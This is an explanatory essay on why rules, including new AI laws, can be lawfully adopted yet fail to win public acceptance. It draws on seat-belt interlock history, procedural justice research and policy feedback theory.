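# When AI Rules Win in Law but Lose Public Legitimacy

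## What is the difference between winning a rule and winning acceptance of it?

A government can make a rule lawfully and still fail to persuade the people it binds to accept it. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), US regulators required new cars from August 1973 to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had pulled out or fastened their belts. Congress cancelled the requirement in October 1974, and President Ford, in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), urged Americans to buckle up anyway.

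Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists study this gap between validity and acceptance, mostly under the name of legitimacy. The gap now matters for AI because governments have begun to pass broad AI laws, and companies, politicians and citizens disagree about whether to keep them.

### Formal wins

A formal win is a rule that a legislature, agency, president or court has validly adopted or upheld. Documents can prove it, such as the text of a statute or order, the record of a vote, or a final judgment. The seat-belt interlock was a formal win. The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), a set of law-school course notes, lists a case between Chrysler and the Department of Transportation in which the court upheld the regulations behind the interlock.

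A rule needs somebody to accept it even to count as law. In *Author's Response*, the constitutional scholar Fallon (2020) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in arguing that the US Constitution is law because judges and other relevant groups treat it as law today, and that Parliament's commands stopped being law in the thirteen American colonies once people there stopped treating them as law. A valid rule therefore has the acceptance of judges and officials, but drivers, employers or software companies may still reject it, which causes most of the trouble.

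### Sociological and normative legitimacy

Fallon distinguishes two senses of legitimacy besides legal validity. A regime or ruling has sociological legitimacy if people think it deserves their respect and perhaps their obedience, whether or not they are right. It has moral legitimacy, which philosophers usually call normative legitimacy, if it really can change what citizens ought to do.

Sociological and moral legitimacy can each exist without the other. Fallon's example of belief without moral right is Nazi Germany, which may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in the 1930s but had no moral legitimacy. The reverse happened with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 judgment in which the US Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. Few people today would say that the Court had no right to do this, but many white Southerners said so at the time,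 and signs in parts of the country called for the impeachment of Chief Justice Earl Warren.

Normative legitimacy is usually a lower standard than justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the philosopher John Rawls's view that an institution can be unjust and still legitimate. Fallon applies the same idea to courts. Nobody can expect to agree with every ruling, so it helps to have a standard by which people can judge a ruling legitimate even when they think it is mistaken. He identifies several possible grounds for legitimacy, including democratic origin and fair procedure. By that standard, a clumsy AI law passed by an elected legislature could well have a claim to respect.

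The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber thought this belief could rest on tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality, and that it produced a steadier social order than self-interest or habit. If he was right about legality, a formal win should bring some acceptance, since some people will accept a rule simply because it was made lawfully.

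In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that defining legitimacy by belief encourages scholars to treat it as successful public relations. By that logic, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that rulers and ruled share beliefs which justify those rules, and that the ruled show consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. He used the term "legitimacy deficit" for cases where shared beliefs fail to justify the rules. His example was the British electoral system, where parties' shares of seats in Parliament had increasingly diverged from their shares of the vote. People's beliefs about representation had not changed, but the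 results no longer matched them, so on Beetham's account legitimacy was already weakening before the public complained.

Policymakers can therefore look for trouble before any protest begins by comparing a proposed rule with what the people under it already believe. In a 1978 survey described by the Transportation Research Board, Americans preferred by two to one that government require automatic crash protection in cars rather than force people to wear seat belts through interlocks or fines. The survey came four years after the repeal, so it is only indirect evidence about opinion in 1974, but it is consistent with a public that wanted safer cars and objected to the compulsion.

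Most social scientists have nevertheless stayed with Weber. Even *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which cites Beetham for its definition, describes legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, which is close to the view Beetham attacked. In this view, legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a rule or authority, that it has the right to bind them. Surveys can measure this belief, though Beetham's criteria better explain why it is missing.

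### Support for an institution and support for its decisions

People can hate a decision and still support the institution that made it. The standard account comes from the political scientist David Easton, who distinguished two kinds of support; *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) summarises and tests it. Specific support is approval of particular leaders, policies and results, and it rises and falls with them. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution and its principles. Easton compared diffuse support to a reservoir of goodwill that builds up through good experiences and protects the institution when it does something unpopular.

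There is experimental evidence that goodwill of this kind helps. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, ran an experiment inside a nationally representative US survey and found that the legitimacy of an institution did affect whether people would accept a policy they objected to. The Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning its legitimacy into acceptance. That is a discouraging result for anyone who hopes to settle a dispute by statute. (Whether fair procedures produce the same effect is a further question, with its own large literature.)

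Easton's idea of a reservoir of support looks less secure. Menzner and Schweizer used 29 waves of a German panel survey, which questioned the same people repeatedly between October 2016 and October 2024. They compared eight measures, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Diffuse support was steadier than specific support, as Easton expected. However, the measures fitted a single scale better than two separate ones, and drops in specific support did not reliably precede drops in diffuse support. A change in almost any measure tended to predict later changes in the others, and earlier satisfaction did little to cushion later disappointment. The study covers one country, and its questions concerned national government rather than particular rules, so I would not discard Easton's distinction because of it. But it does suggest that an unpopular decision can damage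 support for an institution more than the reservoir metaphor implies.

Gibson had earlier found, for example, that the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, considerably reduced support for the Court as an institution. He based that finding on one survey taken right after the decision. In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, he points out that such a survey cannot show whether the loss of support lasts. Researchers have to survey the same people again later to find out.

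### Popularity, legitimacy, compliance and durability

When someone says that a rule "worked" or "failed", they may have any of four things in mind.

| | What it is | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity | How many people like the rule | Opinion polls |
| Legitimacy | Belief that the rule or its maker has the right to bind them | Surveys that ask people whether they would accept a decision they dislike, or fight it |
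| Compliance | Whether people do what the rule requires | Violation rates, inspections, direct observation |
| Durability | How long the rule stays in force with its main duties intact and enforced | Repeals, amendments, delays, enforcement records |

A poll showing 70 percent support for a rule is weak evidence of its legitimacy, because people hardly need a reason to accept what they already want. The answers from the other 30 percent are the informative ones, but they need careful interpretation. *Judicial Elections Acceptance and Legitimacy with Judges as Representatives* explains that people accept a decision when they drop the challenge and move on, even if they still disagree with it.

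People may comply with a rule even as they turn against it. The Transportation Research Board reports that about 28 percent of drivers wore belts in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light, against 59 to 67 percent (depending on the study) in 1974 cars with an interlock, which kept the car from starting until belts were fastened. Judged only by violations, the interlock was a great success, but many owners later disconnected or bypassed it, and Congress then removed the requirement. Penalties also affect compliance. In 1998 and 1999, belt use averaged six percentage points higher in states where fines and court costs came to $30 or more. High compliance may therefore reflect fear of a fine, or a car that will not start, as much as belief in the rule.

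A rule's durability is a poor guide to whether it works or is accepted. After the repeal, regulators settled for a seat-belt warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a 1976 test on rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with this reminder wore their belts, against 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder. The standard was still in force in 2004, almost thirty years later, but it required so little of drivers that they had no reason to oppose it.

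Legitimacy also doesn't guarantee that a law will last, at least when a legislature made it. *Judicial Elections Acceptance and Legitimacy with Judges as Representatives* notes that the winners of an election may overturn policies they dislike, and sometimes have an obligation to. A voter can accept that Congress had the right to pass a law and still campaign for its repeal.

The date of repeal can also be a misleading measure of how long a rule lasted. Legislators may keep a rule on the books but remove its main duties or postpone them year after year, or an agency may not enforce it. In a federal country, the national legislature can also displace a state's rule without the state repealing it, which lawyers call preemption. Measuring durability therefore requires checking whether the duties still apply in practice, as well as whether the law is still on the books.

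### Backlash, earlier opposition and quiet lobbying

Backlash is a hostile reaction that a rule or ruling causes, beyond the opposition that already existed. To show it, researchers need a measurement of opposition from before the rule, or a comparison with similar people the rule did not reach, such as residents of a neighbouring state. Suppose that 40 percent of people opposed a rule the month before its adoption and 40 percent opposed it the month after. Loud protests in the second month would not by themselves establish a backlash, because journalists might only have started paying attention. But if the same 40 percent felt more strongly, and became much more willing to sue, donate money or change their vote over the issue, the rule may have provoked new hostility.

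Before seat-belt interlocks became mandatory, the US government funded a study in which people drove rental cars with various belt reminders and interlocks. According to the Transportation Research Board, a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Regulators could therefore have predicted much of the resistance. But these drivers were reacting to the device, because no mandate was yet in force. Showing a backlash against the mandate would require evidence that hostility grew further once the device became compulsory in cars that people had paid for.

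Some rules fail without any public reaction. A trade association asks a few legislators for an exemption or a later starting date, gets it, and hardly anyone outside the legislature hears about it. The evidence in these cases is different, and includes lobbying disclosures, meeting records, and amendments whose wording matches a company's proposal. Steady opinion polls and little news coverage over the same months would support the conclusion that the public played no part.

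Countermobilization is the broader term for organised action to weaken or repeal a rule, or to punish its backers, through lobbying, lawsuits, elections or protest. It can grow out of a backlash, but it may also continue earlier opposition, as when an industry group that fought a bill keeps fighting it after it passes. A repeal alone therefore doesn't show that there was a backlash.

### The kinds of AI rule

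The legitimacy of AI systems is easy to confuse with the legitimacy of rules about AI. Abiri writes mainly about the power of AI systems and the companies behind them. These systems already rank speech and filter job applicants, and he argues that better performance will not make people accept their authority. Social media platforms gave far more people a way to publish, and the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the terms. The legitimacy of a rule about AI concerns the state's right to bind the companies and organisations that build or use these systems. Someone might reject both kinds of authority, or welcome the rule because they distrust the companies.

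Whose acceptance matters depends on whom the rule binds. Some AI rules apply only to the few companies that develop the most capable models, often called frontier models. A transparency duty requires these companies to publish how they test for and address severe dangers, and an incident-reporting duty requires them to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. California adopted a law of this type in 2025. Most citizens will never have to do anything under such a law, so whether the public likes it and whether the companies accept it are separate questions. Quiet lobbying is probably a greater threat to the law than widespread public anger.

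Other rules place duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as employers or banks that rely on AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing or medical care. The organisation may have to check the system for discrimination, tell people that AI plays a part in the decision and give them a way to challenge the result. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, and parts of the European Union's AI Act impose duties of this kind. These duties can reach many organisations, some of them small, so they are closer to the interlock in that many people feel the burden directly.

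An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies under that person's authority. It needs no vote in the legislature, so it can deliver a formal win quickly, but a successor can usually revoke it just as quickly. It affects private companies mostly indirectly, through what agencies buy, fund and regulate. Agencies often receive the details in a later memorandum. Abiri discusses a 2024 memorandum in which the White House budget office told federal agencies to consult the public about AI uses that affect people's rights, give notice of those uses, and provide human consideration and remedies when a decision went against someone.

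## Do fair procedures make people accept rules they oppose?

In 2024 the White House budget office asked federal agencies for consultation, notice and remedies, which all draw on the idea that people will put up with a decision they dislike if officials reach it fairly. Psychologists have studied this idea since the 1970s as procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how someone made a decision, as distinct from what they decided. The evidence is fairly good for encounters between one official and one person, but much weaker for policies that affect millions. People who think a policy is morally wrong often reject it however the government arrived at it.

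### What people want from a procedure

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded the field with *Procedural Justice* (1975). They studied disputes decided by a third party, such as a judge, and distinguished two kinds of control that the two sides might keep. Decision control is power over the result, such as the right to turn down a proposed settlement. Process control is power over what the judge hears, such as the choice of witnesses and arguments. In some of their laboratory trials, lawyers for each side gathered and presented the evidence, as in American courts. In others, an investigator working for the judge did this. Participants generally thought the trial fairer when their own lawyer ran their case, even if they lost.

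Thibaut and Walker argued that people value a hearing for a practical reason. After handing a decision to a judge, they still want to influence it, and presenting their own evidence is the best way left to do so. If that is their only reason, they won't value a hearing that cannot affect the result.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal thought people judged procedures by more than control, and he proposed six criteria in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). Makkai and Braithwaite adapted them for a study of business regulation, *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), which also drew on work by the psychologist Tom Tyler.

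| Criterion | What it means for a business under inspection |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Inspectors treat different businesses alike |
| Accuracy | Inspectors do what is necessary to get the decision right |
| Correctability | The business can take a complaint about unfair treatment to another body |
| Control (Leventhal called it representation) | Managers can put their case and influence the result |
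| Impartiality | Inspectors show no bias over race, sex, age or nationality |
| Ethicality | Inspectors respect managers' rights |

The criteria can conflict. An inspector who applies a rule identically everywhere scores well on consistency but has little room to respond to what a particular manager tells her.

Allan Lind and Tyler offered a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that fair procedures matter because people read their treatment by an authority as a sign of their standing in the group it represents. A police officer who listens to a driver's excuse and then writes the ticket takes the driver's account more seriously than one who sneers and lets the driver off. If they are right, people should value a hearing even when it comes too late to change the outcome, and should care less about fair treatment from an authority whose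 group means little to them.

### A hearing that comes too late, and a year in Chicago

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations against each other in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a target to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still clearly fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained only part of why speaking made the procedure seem fairer.

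So both explanations seem partly right, in that people want influence and also want a hearing for its own sake. But the stakes were very low, and the students judged fairness without having to live under a rule they objected to.

Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) moved the research out of the laboratory. In 1984 he had 1,575 Chicago residents interviewed by telephone, and 804 of them were interviewed again about a year later. The questions covered their dealings with the police and courts, their views of those institutions, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and illegal parking. The second interview let Tyler compare people's views of the authorities before and after an encounter without relying on their memory of their earlier views.

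People who felt that an officer or judge had treated them fairly saw the authorities as more legitimate afterwards, and feeling fairly treated affected this view more than getting the result they wanted. People who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to get caught. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), a separate analysis of 652 residents with recent experience of the police or courts, he found that people judged fairness by several criteria at once, including the official's honesty and effort to be fair, the chance to state their case, and whether someone could correct a mistake.

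The Chicago study is good evidence about why people obey laws they mostly agree with, but two of its features limit how far it applies to unpopular rules. First, people's own sense of right and wrong predicted their compliance better than their view of the authorities did. Second, Tyler's list also included laws against shoplifting and drunk driving, which hardly anyone objects to in principle.

### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

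Much of the research after Chicago used the same method. Researchers asked people how fairly an authority had treated them and whether they obeyed the law, and usually found that the answers were correlated. Walters and Bolger pooled this work in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (2019), a meta-analysis of 196 effect sizes from 64 studies. They wanted to test Tyler's causal claim that fair treatment raises legitimacy, which then raises compliance.

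Fair treatment was linked to legitimacy, and legitimacy to compliance, even when Walters and Bolger kept only longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. A direct link from fair treatment to compliance, bypassing legitimacy, was weak in the full set of studies and disappeared in the longitudinal ones. If fair treatment makes people more law-abiding, it probably does so by changing what they think of the authority.

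Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that nearly all the evidence linking fair treatment to obeying the law is correlational. A man who respects the law may be polite when an officer stops him, be treated politely in return, and describe the encounter as fair. He would have obeyed the law anyway. Someone who grew up in a neighbourhood with a long history of police abuse may see unfairness in an ordinary stop and feel little duty to obey, and no single officer's manners caused either. Interviewing both people again a year later would not solve this problem. Nagin and Telep wanted evidence that changing what officials do changes how people behave.

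Such evidence was also scarce in research on other authorities. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) describe their 2009 survey of 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that altered the procedure itself, and just three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), by David Weisburd and colleagues, reports the kind of trial that Nagin and Telep had asked for. It covered 120 crime hot spots, which are very small areas with a lot of crime, in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned the hot spots, and the 28 officers who patrolled them, to two groups. One group of officers took a five-day course in procedural justice, which means letting people speak, explaining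 decisions, staying neutral and showing respect. The other group patrolled as usual. Observers went along to see what the officers did.

The course led officers to treat people more fairly than the comparison group did and to make far fewer arrests. Recorded crime in their hot spots fell by 14 percent relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

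But residents' ratings of police legitimacy and of how fairly the police treated people did not differ significantly between the two groups of hot spots. This is a problem for Tyler's chain, because crime fell without any detectable change in the belief that was supposed to reduce it. An earlier review of police programmes by Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) similarly found that the programmes improved satisfaction, cooperation and compliance but had no effect on legitimacy. One likely reason in the 2022 trial is that most residents never dealt with the trained officers, so they had no direct experience of how fair those officers were.

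### Losing a political argument

Unlike a traffic stop, a law applies to everybody at once, and usually some of them campaigned against it. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept the result "losers' consent". In *Losers' Consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson and colleagues argued that democracies depend on it more than on the enthusiasm of winners, who have no reason to resist. They compared surveys from many democracies and found that people who had voted for losing parties were generally less satisfied with how democracy worked. If fair procedure could narrow that gap, governments would have an easy way to settle disputes.

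Esaiasson and colleagues doubt that fair procedures can make people accept rules they oppose. They distinguish between the procedure a government uses and how fair people think it was, which earlier writers tended to treat as the same thing. They also consider outcome favourability, which is how far a decision gives people what they wanted, even for unselfish reasons. For example, someone may oppose a congestion charge because it hurts poor drivers. If losers call an ordinary vote unfair because they lost, perceived fairness and acceptance will be correlated in every survey, but a better procedure will still win over very few people.

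The researchers tested this with 27 experiments in Sweden. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as whether their town should ban religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave high-school classes an average of about $290 each, which they had to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. In each experiment, the researchers varied how the decision was made, recorded who had got their way, and asked everyone how fair the decision was and how willing they were to accept and comply with it.

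In one of the experiments, with 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station, learning that a referendum rather than expert officials had settled the question of religious symbols raised acceptance by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale, while getting the outcome they wanted raised it by more than two. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the referendum made the process seem 0.285 fairer. Moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale went with a 0.378 rise in acceptance, so the referendum added 0.108 through fairness (0.285 × 0.378). A tiny effect in the other direction brings its total to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome also made the process seem fairer, by 0.196, which accounts for 0.074 in acceptance. It added a further 0.323 directly, for a total of 0.397.

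A few of the other comparisons show how much depends on what the researchers changed.

| What the researchers compared | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting one's way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referendum or expert officials (travellers, religious symbols) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Referendum or elected politicians (travellers, religious symbols) | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Experts decide, with or without a class discussion first (real money) | 0.02 | 0.18 |
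| An honest class vote, or one the experimenters interfered with (real money) | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Across all 27 experiments, the median effect was about 0.04 for the procedure and 0.34 for the outcome. The outcome had a statistically significant total effect in every experiment, while the procedure had one in only seven. In 25 of the experiments, winners rated the same process as fairer than losers did.

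Most of the participants were teenagers, so the researchers repeated the test on 1,001 Swedish adults from a randomly recruited panel, using a live controversy over whether towns should be able to ban begging. People again thought a referendum was fairer than a council decision. But the referendum raised their acceptance by 0.02, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while getting the outcome they wanted raised it by 0.42. A referendum is also about the strongest procedural tool a democracy has, and most governments can rarely use it.

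The researcher Robert MacCoun had warned that people's preference for fair procedures could leave them open to manipulation. Judging by the Swedish results, governments would struggle to manipulate people this way.

The experiments covered a narrow range of conditions. Nearly all of the procedures were reasonably decent, and procedure mattered much more when the experimenters cheated by making a class vote again because the "wrong" side had won. The outcome mattered less in the classrooms, where pupils had to live with a real decision among friends, than in the imaginary cases. Everyone also judged a single decision straight after hearing about it. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years. This fits Lind and Tyler's 1988 conclusion that procedure affects attitudes to institutions more than attitudes to particular results.

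However, there is some evidence that supporting a procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision they oppose. *Do governance reforms affect public acceptance* (Amsterdam Centre for European Studies, 2022) reports this result from an experiment about glyphosate, a weedkiller whose approval has divided Europeans. The researchers asked people whether they wanted the chemical authorised, and later whether they would accept the opposite decision if it came out of a procedure they supported. The decision was hypothetical, so the finding is about how people expect they would react.

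The two sets of results may be compatible. The Swedish team measured the average effect of a government switching from one procedure to another, while the glyphosate study looked at people who got a procedure they personally favoured. If half the public trusts experts and the other half wants a referendum, any switch will please some people and annoy others, so average acceptance will barely change.

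In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and two colleagues found that citizens reward politicians for listening and for explaining a decision, and that both work better than following majority opinion. But the reward depends on citizens believing that the politicians paid attention, and people on the losing side, whom a consultation is supposed to win over, found that hard to believe.

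### When the result seems morally wrong

The psychologist Linda Skitka thinks that even a fair procedure won't make some losers accept the outcome. She uses the term "moral mandate" for a strong attitude held with equally strong moral conviction. A commuter may care intensely about a new bypass without thinking that its opponents are doing wrong. But someone who believes that assisted dying is murder thinks its supporters are doing wrong, and would see a law allowing it as permitting murder even if it was passed by a correct procedure.

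A US Supreme Court case gave Skitka and her colleagues a chance to test the idea. Oregon allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for them, and the federal government argued that the attorney general could stop this under drug-control law. The project's abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives two competing predictions made before the ruling. Most earlier research implied that people would accept the decision because they generally thought the Court's procedures were fair. Skitka's work implied that people with a moral mandate would care very little about procedure. The team planned to question the same people before and after the ruling, using a nationally representative panel with extra participants from Oregon.

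The Court ruled for Oregon in January 2006. In *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle reported that people with strong moral convictions about assisted dying judged the decision largely by whether it matched those convictions. Believing beforehand that the Court was legitimate did little to make them accept a ruling they found immoral. In Gibson and colleagues' survey experiment, an institution's legitimacy did help people accept a policy they opposed. That result can still be right about the public as a whole, because an average can hide a minority who will not accept such a policy.

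That minority may also trust the authority less from the start. *Gut Reactions* (2009), a companion paper, drew on a survey of 727 Americans about how far they trusted the Supreme Court to rule on assisted dying. People with stronger moral convictions trusted it less to make the right decision. More religious people trusted it more, so moral conviction has a different effect from religious belief.

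Jaime Napier and Tyler (2008) disputed Skitka's account. They re-examined the evidence behind her earlier studies and argued that people with moral convictions still give some weight to fair procedure. They disagree with Skitka about how much. In the Oregon case, fair procedure doesn't seem to have changed many minds.

Enforcing a rule that people find immoral can do further harm. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports that when authorities punish an act that people morally agree with, those people think less of the authority and become less willing to obey the law. Heavy penalties are therefore a risky answer to moral opposition, because the damage extends beyond the one rule.

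### Companies under inspection

A company's managers have feelings about their standing in a community, and they decide how hard the company tries to comply. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the director of an American nursing-home trade association as saying that an administrator who resented a fine would take the money out of the residents' food budget and blame the bureaucrats.

Some earlier evidence suggested that fair treatment matters to businesses. Makkai and Braithwaite describe a 1993 study by Lind and colleagues of American civil lawsuits that courts had sent to arbitration. Corporate representatives who thought the arbitration was fair were more likely to accept the award instead of seeking a trial.

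Makkai and Braithwaite studied whether fairness also improves compliance with regulation. In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing-home inspection from the states and set 31 standards, including ones for health care, privacy and fire safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and marked each standard as met or not met. They then discussed with the staff the ratings and how to fix any problems. Inspectors visited 410 homes, and most of the 341 return visits came 18 to 20 months later. The researchers asked the homes' directors of nursing what they thought of the process, both between the visits and after them.

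Directors who thought the inspectors were fair were much more satisfied with the whole system (a correlation of 0.54). Their satisfaction was barely related to their home's own ratings, with correlations of 0.01 for the first inspection and 0.15 for the second. This is the reverse of the Swedish pattern, in which people cared mostly about the result.

However, among the 192 homes with complete enough data to test, those whose directors thought the process fair overall had not improved their care significantly more than the others by the second visit. Directors' estimates of how likely and how severe punishment would be did not predict improvement either. Control, which Thibaut and Walker had put at the centre of their theory twenty years earlier, was the only one of the six criteria that did. Homes improved more when directors felt that the inspectors had listened and had taken notice of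 what they said.

Pushy directors probably did not talk the inspectors into higher ratings, a possibility Makkai and Braithwaite take seriously. When independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes separately, their scores agreed almost perfectly (correlations of 0.93 to 0.96), which would be unlikely if ratings depended on who argued hardest.

Praise did even better than control. Homes improved more when their inspectors regularly gave credit and encouragement, and a typical difference in praise between inspection teams corresponded to about one and a half extra standards out of the 31. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), an earlier paper on the same homes, Braithwaite and Makkai found partial support for the idea that directors complied more when they expected inspectors to notice violations, but none for the idea that likely or severe penalties made a difference.

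The regulator faced little conflict here. The average director agreed with the inspectors on 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and hardly any had ever appealed. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that other kinds of fairness, such as impartiality or a working appeal system, could matter more where businesses and inspectors are in conflict. A nursing home with one director is also very different from a multinational company, where the person who meets the regulator may be a lawyer with no power over the product.

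Fair procedures seem to matter only when people deal with the regulator directly. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond‐Compliance Behavior*, Cohen, Vandenbergh and colleagues (2018) gave business professionals imaginary situations in which a company might break environmental rules or do more than the rules required. Fair treatment and the legitimacy of the law noticeably affected their answers only when the manager in the situation had direct contact with the regulator.

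### What carries over to AI rules

Tyler's findings apply most directly to people affected by a decision that AI helped to make, such as an applicant refused a loan by a bank. The applicant faces one organisation making one decision about her, much like a driver facing an officer. Abiri relies on this research when he recommends short, plain-language letters explaining serious decisions and a predictable way to get someone to review them. Those measures could well make a refusal easier to accept, but they would not necessarily make anyone, including the bank, accept the law that requires them.

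Meta set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals over posts on its platforms and publishes reasoned opinions, much like a court. Abiri thinks this can justify how Meta moderates speech but leaves open why Meta should have so much power over speech. A frontier developer that writes careful rules for its models and lets outsiders appeal against them would face the same objection.

The nursing-home results are more useful for rules that bind frontier developers, because there are few enough of these companies for a regulator to know them all. Officials could discuss a draft finding with the engineers responsible before publishing it, as the Australian inspectors did with nursing staff, and could praise a company when it does something well. This would take few resources, but the private conversations that make a company feel fairly treated can look like favouritism to everyone else.

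A law on high-risk AI systems may cover thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, and most will never hear from the regulator unless something goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues' evidence suggests that the regulator's fairness will matter little to them. They will judge the law by its text, its cost and what their trade association tells them.

Most citizens are further away still. The residents in Weisburd's trial lived on the very streets that the trained officers patrolled, and their view of police legitimacy did not change. A voter who hears about an AI law on the news has even less to go on, and will probably ask whether it does what he wants. Here the Swedish experiments are the closest match, and they suggest that an ordinary consultation before experts decide will win over few opponents. (Citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted consultation ask more of participants, and researchers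 have run separate experiments on them.)

Moral conviction on both sides could make it harder for fair procedures to win acceptance of AI rules. Some people think it is wrong to build machines that might escape human control and endanger everyone, while others think it is wrong to slow down a technology that could cure diseases. If Skitka is right, neither group will accept defeat just because a legislature held enough hearings. An ordinary opinion poll cannot show how large these groups are, since it records only how many people favour a rule and perhaps how strongly. Skitka's surveys also measure how far a person's position reflects their core moral beliefs, and anyone planning an AI law could measure this too.

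Procedure still matters to a legislature, because a bad one can do damage. Holding a class discussion did not make Swedish pupils more willing to accept an expert's decision, but they did mind when the experimenters made them vote again. A government that rushes an AI bill through overnight, or keeps reopening a vote until it wins, may turn people who had no strong view about AI against the law.

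## How can a new rule create its own opposition?

A rushed or rigged vote can turn people against a rule, but even a properly adopted rule can create opposition or lose support once it takes effect. It may cost companies money, take away something people were used to, or satisfy its supporters so well that they stop defending it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics.

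### Policies that build support and policies that lose it

The idea goes back to the political scientist E.E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". According to Campbell's *Policy makes Politics*, Schattschneider was studying tariffs, and later scholars added that different types of policy mobilise people in different ways. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) identified two main ways that policies affect politics. They give people resources and incentives to take part in politics, and information that shapes how they see the world.

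Social Security, the American public pension, is an example of positive, or self-reinforcing, feedback. It gives retired people something worth defending, and they feel they have earned it because they paid contributions while working. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, grew as the programme did. Politicians who might have wanted to cut pensions then faced a large, organised group of voters.

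Support of this kind takes years to build. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited research showing that a government programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. Programmes that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged. A safety rule may win defenders more slowly than a pension, because nobody receives a monthly payment from it.

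Feedback can also be negative. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, whose work Patashnik draws on, call a policy self-undermining when its own effects make a major change of direction more likely. They describe three ways this can happen.

First, the policy may impose losses that organised groups did not expect. Leah Stokes, who studied clean-energy laws in American states, calls the uncertainty about a law's effects when it passes "the fog of enactment". Utilities and fossil-fuel companies underestimated some of these laws and attacked them once the costs became clear. Second, ambitious politicians may point out to voters what they are losing. Third, dissatisfied groups may develop alternatives to the policy, which makes it easier to replace. This third route can fail. In 2017, Republicans could not repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, largely because they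 could not agree on a replacement that would spare some twenty million people from losing coverage.

A policy can gain and lose support at the same time. Farmers, fuel manufacturers and environmental groups all backed the European Union's early policy of supporting biofuels, but some of them turned against the policy when its effects on land use and food prices became better known. The EU then reduced its support for biofuels but did not end it.

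### Patashnik's theory of countermobilization

In *Countermobilization*, the fullest account of negative feedback, Patashnik (2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Overreach means going further than voters want, which is tempting for a party that has just won narrowly and may soon lose power.

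A backlash needs motives, means and opportunities, Patashnik explained in an interview on the podcast Trending Globally (*How backlash came to define American politics*, 2024). Besides a grievance, people need the money and political knowledge to fight, and allies who will take up their cause.

He used the Affordable Care Act as his main example. Its opponents had several motives. The law required people to buy insurance or pay a tax penalty, and some insurance plans disappeared because they did not meet its standards. It also reduced payments to doctors and hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Many older people feared for their own care, even though the law did not directly cut their benefits. Doctors and older people had the means to fight the law because they were already well organised. The Republican Party gave them the opportunity by opposing it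 as a bloc, and the backlash helped the party gain more than 60 seats in the House of Representatives in 2010.

The law survived, but Congress later repealed its tax penalty, its tax on expensive insurance plans, and its board meant to control costs. The economists who had helped design the law considered some of these its most important parts.

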